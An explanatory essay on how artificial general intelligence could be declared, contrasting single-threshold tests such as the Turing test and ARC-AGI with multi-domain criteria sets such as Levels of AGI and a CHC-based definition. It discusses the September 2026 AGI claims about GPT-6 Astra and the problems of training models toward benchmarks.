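# Declaring Artificial General Intelligence: Single Thresholds and Multi-Domain Criteria Sets

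## What it means to declare that AI has become general

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive ability, although definitions differ. In September 2026 several prominent people said that it had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "I think we're there" (Constantin, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that Astra had achieved AGI. Roytburg counted this as Huang's third such declaration (*AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). Neither Brockman nor Huang named a test that the model had passed.

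### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI that is at least as complex and fast as the human brain, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle.

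Few people in AI noticed Gubrud's paper, and the phrase entered the field by another route, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted an alternative to the title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

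*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, sets the book's definition beside Gubrud's. For Goertzel and Pennachin, an AGI has some self-understanding and self-control, solves varied problems in varied contexts, and learns to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. Their definition does not mention humans, whereas Gubrud's standard is human replacement. That difference still matters, because a system could meet Goertzel and Pennachin's definition while doing most things worse than an average person.

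The new term "artificial general intelligence" caught on among researchers who thought their field was heading in the wrong direction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time on games.

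### Breadth and depth

"General" refers to breadth, the range of things a system can do, while "human-level" refers to depth, how well it does them. The two vary independently. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* gives two examples. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models could barely put a sentence together, yet people could ask them about almost anything.

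Someone who cares mainly about breadth can date AGI much earlier than someone who cares about depth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because that year's language models could do tasks they had not been directly trained to do. Others now use "AGI" to mean something well above human ability. Goertzel, who expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving, calls that level "an arbitrary point".

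Breadth is also hard to define. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is completely general, since every system handles some kinds of problem better than others. The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists at all, in people or machines. The range of abilities people expect has also changed over time. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell notes that once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects, definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks and covered only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

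In 2023, DeepMind researchers proposed Levels of AGI, a scheme that grades a system's depth of performance from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" and separately classifies its breadth as narrow or general. But Scientific American pointed out that the scheme did not specify which tasks to use or how many a system must manage to count as general. Anyone deciding whether AI has become general has to choose both a list of domains and a required level of performance.

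### Defining, measuring and declaring

People arguing about AGI often conflate three acts. Defining AGI means saying what the term covers. Measuring a system means finding out what it can do under stated conditions. Declaring AGI means issuing a verdict that other people will act on.

On the day of the Astra launch, Constantin gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans, while Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, quoted the one in the company's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could easily meet the first definition but not the second. It might reason better than nearly everyone and still fail at most jobs because it loses track of a project after a week. Neither definition includes a test. Someone would still have to list the economically valuable work, decide how much of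 it counts as "most", and choose the humans for the comparison.

Measurement can go ahead without an agreed definition. Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system and a large sample of people the same broad set of tasks and comparing the results. They want the tasks kept private, so that the answers cannot have appeared in the system's training data, and they want an independent party to check both tasks and results. Testers must also decide what to test. A model usually works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, and the same model can score very differently in two harnesses. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, though they admit that a better harness then makes the model look more intelligent.

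A declaration goes beyond both because it is supposed to have consequences. Reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Under that agreement, a formal statement from OpenAI would have changed the two companies' obligations to each other. By September, such a statement committed OpenAI to far less. Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra fitted the definition, as reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) distinguishes welcoming an era from saying "We have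 measured AGI and Astra passed."

Keeping the acts separate makes it easier to find the error in a claim. A better test will not fix a definition that nobody can apply. And even when the scores are good, someone with a stake in the result can read too much into them, which is why the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company sells AI chips, had a financial incentive to declare AGI.

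### Baselines, percentiles and cut-offs

If the standard is human ability, testers need a human baseline, meaning the scores that a sample of people achieve on the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. A sample of working specialists would set a much higher bar, so the same answers could look outstanding against the first group and mediocre against the second.

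Given a baseline, testers can turn a raw score into a percentile, the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms. A system at the 50th percentile, the median, did better than half the sample. Percentiles are easy to confuse with the percentage of questions answered correctly. On an easy task, a system might get 95% of the questions right and still land at the 20th percentile because most people did better.

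A cut-off is the point on a scale at which a yes-or-no verdict changes. It can be useful without marking a natural boundary, provided that somebody can say what it is for. Blood pressure, for example, varies smoothly from person to person, with no sharp break between the healthy and the ill. In 2017 the main American cardiology bodies lowered their line for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 (the upper of the two numbers in a reading), and millions of people gained a diagnosis although their health had not changed. The cardiologists based the new line on the risk of strokes and heart attacks.

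Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can give very different results when it repeats the same task, especially one with many steps. A system that scores just above a cut-off on one test run may score just below it on the next, so they ask for an estimate of uncertainty with every score.

### Four rules and one set of scores

Suppose testers score an AI system in four domains against a sample of adults. It reaches the 95th percentile in reasoning, the 98th in general knowledge, the 45th in planning and the 20th in learning new skills. The cut-off is the median throughout, so only the rule that turns scores into a verdict varies.

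| Rule | What it requires | Result for this system | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | The 50th percentile on one chosen test, here reasoning | 95th | AGI |
| Polythetic | The 50th percentile in any three of the four domains | Two domains | Not AGI |
| Conjunctive | The 50th percentile in all four domains | Two domains | Not AGI |
| Compensatory | An average percentile of at least 50 | 64.5 | AGI |

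A polythetic rule requires a sufficient number of items from a list, in any combination, while a conjunctive rule requires all of them. A compensatory rule, the simplest being an average, lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another.

If planning in the example improves from the 45th percentile to the 52nd, the polythetic rule classifies the system as AGI, while the other three verdicts stay the same. If learning instead falls from the 20th percentile to zero, so that the system outperforms nobody at learning a new skill, the average drops only to 59.5 and the system still passes the compensatory rule. The system passes the single threshold because the testers chose reasoning, and would have failed if they had chosen learning. Under the conjunctive rule, a serious weakness in any domain means failure, but at least half of the people in the sample would fail too, since half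 of them fall below the median in reasoning alone.

Two people could thus agree on every score and still disagree about whether the system is an AGI. They would disagree less often if its scores were close together, but AI systems tend to be jagged, meaning much stronger in some abilities than in others. Whether a jagged system counts as an AGI depends heavily on the rule for combining its scores. Burnell and colleagues lean towards strictness in one respect, since they expect a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

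### Why medicine names conditions by their signs

Doctors have long had to make judgments of this kind without a decisive test. A syndrome is a group of signs and symptoms that tend to occur together, and doctors often name one before they know its cause. In 1982 American health officials named a pattern of rare infections and cancers in people whose immune systems had failed acquired immune deficiency syndrome, or AIDS. Researchers isolated the virus that causes it the following year, and a blood test came into use in 1985. Until then, doctors had to diagnose AIDS by its signs. The name still allowed doctors in different cities to count the same kind of patient, and it helped researchers work out where to look for a cause.

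Much of psychiatry has no equivalent of a blood test. Psychiatrists diagnose depression with a largely polythetic rule, under which a patient needs five symptoms from a list of nine. The diagnosis then affects the patient's treatment, insurance and sick leave.

Similarly, there is no agreed marker inside a machine that would show it to be generally intelligent, so people who want a verdict must rely on outward signs, and a list of signs is a respectable way to do that. But signs are grouped as a syndrome because they tend to occur together. People who do well on one set of mental tests also tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called *g*, though others dispute that reading. Goertzel liked the word "general" partly because it echoes *g*. The human evidence cannot show whether the abilities of AI systems are correlated in the same way.

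### Three positions

Some people want to declare AGI using a single test or measure with one pass mark. Huang offered such a threshold in March 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Roytburg noted that Huang did not mention this threshold in his September post.

Others want a criteria set, which grades several domains separately and combines the grades into a verdict by a stated rule. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks that a well-educated adult could do, such as mastering a new video game within hours. Such a list becomes a criteria set when it includes a rule for how many tasks a system must complete.

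The remaining position is to publish a cognitive profile, which compares the system's scores in each domain with those of a human sample, without declaring that AI has become general. Burnell and colleagues come close to this. Even if a system reached the 99th percentile in all ten of their faculties, they would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusion from those scores.

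## The case for one test and one pass mark

People who favour a single test want to prevent the kind of switch Huang made in September, when he declared AGI without mentioning his own threshold, the $1 billion company. Agreeing on a test and a pass mark stops companies from picking a definition after seeing what their models are good at, and critics from adding requirements after a model has succeeded. Outsiders can run the test themselves. Forecasters can predict when a model will pass and later find out whether they were right, which nobody can do with a claim that the world has entered "the AGI era".

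In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng (2026) wants a test because he thinks hype is misleading people. He writes that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually justify this by setting a much lower bar than the public has in mind. He has seen high-school students avoid whole fields of study because they expect AGI to make those fields pointless, and chief executives plan investments around abilities that AI is unlikely to have in a year or two. He argues that a clear pass mark would correct such beliefs even if every system failed, and that a company whose system passed would have built something of real value.

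A pass mark can also apply to a quantity, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete unaided, which the evaluation organisation METR measures. But most well-known proposals are tests of whether a machine can hold a conversation, do a job, make a discovery or learn something unfamiliar.

### Conversation

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each claiming to be the human, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing regarded the test as very general because the judge could raise almost any subject. He also argued that people who could not tell the two apart would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

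In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) reported the first systems to pass this three-party version. They ran the experiment with 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then repeated it with 158 people from the online research platform Prolific. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes and then named the human. A system passed if judges named it as the human at a rate not significantly below 50%, the rate expected from random guessing. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysed 1,023 games.

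Judges decided that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, was the human in 73% of its games. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 was 56%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, writes very short messages and does not know much about the world. Without that persona, their rates fell to 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%, which suggests that the judges were not just guessing.

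Even with a pass mark this precise, the verdict can depend on details of the experiment. Among the undergraduates, Llama won 45% of its 108 games. That was too close to 50% to rule out chance, so Llama passed. The same rate over 400 games would have been significantly below 50%, and Llama would have failed. Turing did not specify who should judge or what incentives judges should have, and the students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants.

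The judges also asked few of the questions that Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's ignorance of something was one of the most reliable reasons for judging it human, so a machine that knows more than any person has to hide its knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, not intelligence directly, and that no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent.

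### Employment

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed testing machines on work instead of imitation. Under his employment test, AI reaches human level when machines can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists Nilsson's test among many proposals, none of which researchers generally accept.

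Testing a machine on work has an advantage over testing it on conversation, because employers already know what competent performance looks like and have no reason to care whether a bookkeeper seems human. But somebody would have to run the test across thousands of occupations and decide how to treat physical jobs. The result would also depend on when the test was run, since people stop doing some jobs once machines can do them. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", has the same difficulties.

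Ng's Turing-AGI Test uses a sample of work instead of surveying all jobs. The candidate, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and software such as Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without telling the candidate in advance what it will be. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls while giving it feedback. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

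This test would catch failures that a five-minute chat cannot, such as forgetting on Wednesday what a supervisor explained on Monday. Ng also thinks it is harder to prepare for than a published set of questions, because the judge can choose any job that a remote worker might do. But he does not specify how many jobs a system must manage, and one that excels in a call centre might fail at accounting. Requiring success in every job tested would be a conjunctive rule across occupations, which few professionals could pass.

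### Scientific discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a much harder test. In remarks at Davos in 2025, transcribed in DebateUS's *What is Artificial General Intelligence?*, he wondered whether a system could come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. He also wanted to know whether a machine could have invented a game as elegant as Go. Playing Go brilliantly would not be enough for him, nor would proving somebody else's conjecture. The Free Press Journal reported a more exact version of the relativity test in October 2026, in which developers would train a system only on what was known in 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory.

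The test is appealing partly because physicists already know the answer and could check the result. If the training data stopped in 1911, the system could not have copied the answer. But keeping the data clean would be difficult, because a modern editor's footnote in an old text could reveal the theory. The people running the test would also know what they were hoping to see, and could steer the system towards it without meaning to.

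A deeper problem with using discovery as a threshold for human-level ability is that almost no human could pass. A system could fail the test and still match an ordinary adult at everything an ordinary adult does. Passing would show extraordinary ability in theoretical physics, but not the ability to learn a new job or look after a project for a month. To support a declaration of AGI, a test has to reliably pass general systems and fail narrow ones.

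### Learning something new

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, gave a principled reason for choosing one kind of test over others. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with and how much experience it has had. Skill at a task does not measure this, he argued, because developers can raise skill as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. If two systems play a game equally well but one needed a thousand times as much practice, that one is less intelligent by his definition, other things being equal.

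People wrongly infer a machine's intelligence from its skill because the inference usually works for humans. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have learned, and can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program because it has no such history. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks. He also dismisses the Turing test because it relies on unreliable human judges with no clear protocol. Ng's test would also rely on judges, but they could at least compare the system's work with a professional's.

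Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to measure learning of this kind. Each task in the original version, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair a rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey, likens the pairs to a handful of training examples. Every task has its own rule, and the test-taker needs no language or specialised knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and symmetry.

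In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, which became a non-profit foundation that runs competitions and publishes new versions of the test. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required the solver to apply several rules in sequence. ARC-AGI-3 changed the format to simple video games, which the foundation describes in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player gets no instructions or stated goal and must find out by trial what the controls do and what counts as winning. Later levels require the player to combine lessons from earlier ones.

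| Version | Typical time for a person | An early score | A later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 30 seconds a task | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 87.5%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 5 minutes a task | 24%, winner of the 2025 competition | 89.2%, Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 8 minutes a game, if solved | 0.43%, GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

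The first version of ARC-AGI lasted five years, the second no more than fifteen months and the third less than six months. When o3 overtook ARC-AGI-1, its best result on 100 hidden tasks cost about $456,000 in computing, or $4,560 per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A person would do a task for roughly $5. Cost did not hold up progress for long. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 by mid-November 2026.

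### What a human score of 100% means

When ARC Prize launched the third version, it announced that humans scored 100% and the most advanced AI models of the time scored 0.26%. To test humans, the foundation paid members of the public to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco playing games they had never seen before. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so the human score of 100% means that each game was solved by some of the people who tried it.

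A typical person does much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42%, at the 25 public games. More than four in five players failed to finish two of the games. The hidden games used for official scores are harder.

ARC Prize scores an AI system on efficiency as well as on finishing games. It compares the number of actions the system takes on each level with a human baseline, the median for the people who completed that level. If the baseline is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, the score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Squaring the ratio gives a low score to a system that finds the answer by trying everything. A system with a perfect score has finished every level about as efficiently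 as the people who completed it, so it has done better than most people would.

The original baseline was the second-best player on each level, which gave too much weight to a single lucky run, and in April 2026 ARC Prize replaced it with the median player. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The choice of harness made far more difference. The technical report had said that official scores would not involve a harness, but ARC Prize now reports results under two, and Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Agreeing on a test in advance does not help much unless people also agree on the testing conditions.

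### Training for the test

Any well-known threshold gives developers a reason to aim at it, and they can do so without cheating. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training tasks for ARC-AGI-1. Anyone was free to use those tasks, but training on them made it harder to tell how well o3 would have handled an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

From the start, Chollet kept some tasks hidden so that a model could not memorise the answers. According to the technical report, developers can get round this without seeing a hidden task. They ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden task is no longer very new to the model. ARC Prize believes this happened to the first two versions, intentionally or not. While testing Google's Gemini 3, ARC Prize staff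 noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct code numbers for ARC's colours, which the prompt had not mentioned.

For the third version, the foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and deliberately made the hidden ones different from them. An experiment suggests that this difference matters, because a strategy that works on one kind of game can fail on another. Researchers built a harness while studying a few of the games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness on a variant of one public game, and zero without it. On another game, the model scored zero with or without the harness.

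Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in a hidden test, so they have to trust the organisation that holds them. ARC Prize accepted sponsorship for ARC-AGI-3 from five leading AI labs, and it might then be grading some of their products. It set up an independent academic panel to audit its procedures, which partly addresses this concern. It is also impossible to tell from a hidden test whether a lab has trained its model on thousands of similar games. Chollet himself wrote on X in February 2026 that he expected the third version to last about a year, and that scores would rise fast if the big labs targeted it.

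Replacing a test every year or two gives developers less time to prepare for it. But the case for a single threshold began with the promise that nobody would change it, and regular replacement breaks that promise. Ng proposes fixing the procedure and letting the judge vary the questions. That keeps developers from preparing for the test, but two judges may set work of very different difficulty, so the same system could pass with one and fail with the other.

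### Moving the goalposts

When a machine passes a test, people tend to say it was the wrong test. The writer Pamela McCorduck described a chorus of critics who responded to each success in AI, from checkers onwards, by saying "that's not thinking". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote in February 2025 that some models already passed the Turing test in a sense, but the bar for AGI had risen as the technology advanced.

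The critics may be dishonest. They may have set a standard because they expected machines to fail it, then chosen another when machines succeeded, so that no result could ever count against them. Or they may have learned something from the machines' success. People had assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, and then Deep Blue won without it. Chollet takes this second view of McCorduck's examples. He thinks that people who complain about moving goalposts confuse the programmers' intelligence with that of the program they wrote.

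One way to choose between the two readings is to look at what critics said before any system passed. On the Turing test, this favours the critics. Keith Gunderson objected in 1964 that human judges are easy to fool, and others repeated the point in the 1990s, decades before GPT-4.5 existed. Jones and Bergen's results partly support them, since almost a quarter of judges picked ELIZA over a real person. Somebody who had accepted the test for years and criticised it only in 2025 would have more need to justify the change.

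ARC Prize has been less consistent. In December 2024, when o3 beat the first version of the test, Chollet wrote that the test was "not an acid test for AGI" and that he did not think o3 was AGI. But a 2025 preview page, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, presented the new version as a measure of human-like intelligence and said that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" when a system matches human learning efficiency. In April 2026 the foundation published its human results as evidence that "we do not yet have AGI."

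GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the model surpassed human parity by the test's own measure, but says this does not prove AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise called the result impressive but no proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task".

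ARC Prize can fairly reply that it gave the same warning at the launch, and that it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is more than matching human learning in a set of small games. So the charge of dishonesty looks weak. Still, the foundation had encouraged people to treat failure on the test as evidence that AGI had not arrived, while reserving the right to say that success did not show that it had. That is a reasonable way to use a research tool, but it does not give a threshold for declaring AGI, since no score would have been enough.

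When models passed, the designers learned that a leading model generally played about as efficiently as a person once it had worked out the rules. They had expected machines to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. Researchers are still investigating what success on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, meant. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 task has learned the underlying rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related problems, or has only produced the right grid.

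In his discussion of o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This single threshold allows for an endless supply of new tests, so he could reject each pass without contradicting himself. It is hard to apply, because a failure to find such a task might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas. Outsiders can still watch whether new benchmarks remain easy for ordinary people. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of whether AI can improve itself, which most people would not find easy either. If the next benchmark drops the requirement that ordinary people can pass it, AGI may be close by Chollet's criterion.

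## The case for a set of graded criteria

GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 did not show whether the model could remember last week's conversation, follow a film or write an obituary without inventing facts. People who favour a criteria set think any single test will have this problem, because generality means being able to do many kinds of task, and success at one kind is evidence about the others only if the abilities are correlated.

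A list of grades also shows what a system lacks. A firm that wants an AI bookkeeper can check whether the system remembers what a client told it in March, and a developer can see where to work next. Training hard for one item may raise only that item's grade. A critic who adds a requirement after a system has succeeded has to change a published list, where everyone can see the addition.

A set of graded criteria requires more decisions than a single threshold. Somebody has to choose the domains, grade each one and combine the grades, and the best-known proposals differ mainly in how much of this they specify in advance.

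### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. They judge a system by what it can do rather than how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or work like a brain. They require good performance as well as generality, in response to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who had declared AGI achieved on the basis of breadth. A model that attempts any sum but often gets it wrong is general but does not perform well enough to count as AGI.

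The tasks should be cognitive. A system does not need a body, but it does need metacognitive abilities, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask a person for help. It has to succeed only in tests, not in deployment, because the law or public unease might keep a capable system out of use. The tasks should also resemble things people value in ordinary life, even if a quiz would be easier to score. Morris and colleagues also want to describe the path to AGI in stages instead of setting a single threshold, much as engineers grade the automation of cars.

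The grid plots performance against breadth. Its examples date from September 2023, and Morris and colleagues presented the scheme at a major machine-learning conference in July 2024.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None by AI | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
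| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, testers would compare a system's English prose only with that of people fluent in English. This makes the scheme stricter than it looks, because most people are skilled at only some things. Many people would reach the Competent level across most of a task list made up of reading, arithmetic and planning a trip, but no one would if the list contained enough specialist work.

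A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, Morris and colleagues estimated that the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, so they counted as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI best matched most earlier definitions of AGI, but they placed the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at Exceptional. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may have different levels in mind.

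A separate scale describes how much a system does on its own. At level 0 a person does everything. At level 1 the AI is a tool that automates small parts of a task, at level 2 it is a consultant that does substantial work when asked, and at level 3 it is an equal collaborator. At level 4 the AI leads and a person guides it, and at level 5 it acts alone. Greater ability makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one. A driving examiner, for instance, will want the candidate to drive even if the car could drive itself. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, whereas under Levels of AGI a system that only answers questions could count as AGI.

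Morris and colleagues did not say which tasks belong on the list, how many count as "most", or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are not good at everything either. A system that matches the median skilled adult on 70 out of 100 tasks would be a Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but not if it means at least 90%.

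They also wrote that testers can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do but the system cannot. That is hard to reconcile with allowing a few failures. To resolve this, they propose a benchmark that testers keep adding to until any remaining failures are too peculiar to matter in practice. It is difficult to say when to stop adding tasks, as it is with Chollet's search for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI.

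### How psychologists arrived at a list of abilities

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd contrasts the vague "wide range" of tasks in *Levels of AGI* with a later proposal that names its domains. That proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025), defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which the psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's 33 authors, helped develop. The other authors include Yoshua Bengio, Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus.

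CHC theory is based on factor analysis. Psychologists give a large group of people many short tests and calculate how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate. They then look for a smaller number of underlying abilities, called factors, that would produce those correlations.

Suppose a single factor lies behind all the tests, and vocabulary scores correlate with it at 0.8 and general-knowledge scores at 0.7. The two tests should then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If they actually correlate at 0.75, the single factor does not fully explain why people who know many words also tend to know many facts. The psychologist then adds another factor, perhaps for acquired knowledge, and repeats the comparison with the other tests. Nobody observes a factor directly, and analysts who make different technical choices can arrive at different factors.

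Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn used factor analysis to separate reasoning about unfamiliar problems from knowledge built up over a lifetime. John Carroll published a large survey of factor-analytic studies in 1993, and later psychologists merged his scheme with theirs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes the result as three layers, with general capacity at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and many narrow abilities underneath. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nearly all major intelligence tests given to individuals followed this design, explicitly or implicitly, by the 2000s.

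Criteria based on the theory have an advantage over a committee's list because psychologists developed the theory over decades to describe people, with no stake in whether a particular AI system would pass.

### Ten domains and two scores

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains, each weighted 10%. They left out touch and movement to measure the mind rather than the body. A score of 100% means AGI. The figures below are their 2025 results, with each domain scored out of ten percentage points.

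| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, long documents, essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
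| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple things quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Separate scores for each ability show where GPT-5 improved and where it still falls short, which its total score of 57% does not. It gained 30 points on its predecessor, mostly in reasoning, mathematics, hearing and sight. It gained nothing in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of its 43 missing points.

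Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give examples and set standards, rather than supplying a finished set of questions. Anyone can then test a model and fill in the grades by hand. They divide each domain into smaller skills. In mathematics, arithmetic is worth two points, one for sums with numbers of up to five digits and one for word problems. A model earns both points if it scores above 95% on GSM8K, a public set of school word problems, and the grader has checked that it did not memorise the answers and still succeeds when the questions are reworded.

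The standard for science is the top mark in Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. A system earns one point for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology, and the full two points for proficiency in two of them. Some of the other tasks are more everyday. The grader might ask how many r's there are in "raspberry", or play the opening of "White Christmas", stop before the last word of the title and ask what comes next.

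The grades do not compare a system with a sample of adults, so 57% is not a percentile. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a perfect score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so a typical graduate might not get 100%. Full marks in algebra, for example, require solving competition-level problems.

The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any later model to their website by August 2026, and GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 gives a small indication of what might have changed. The definition places ARC-style puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost two points for induction and one for adapting to feedback. A model that gained those three points but otherwise matched GPT-5 would score 60% instead of 57%, a small increase for a result that some people took as proof of AGI.

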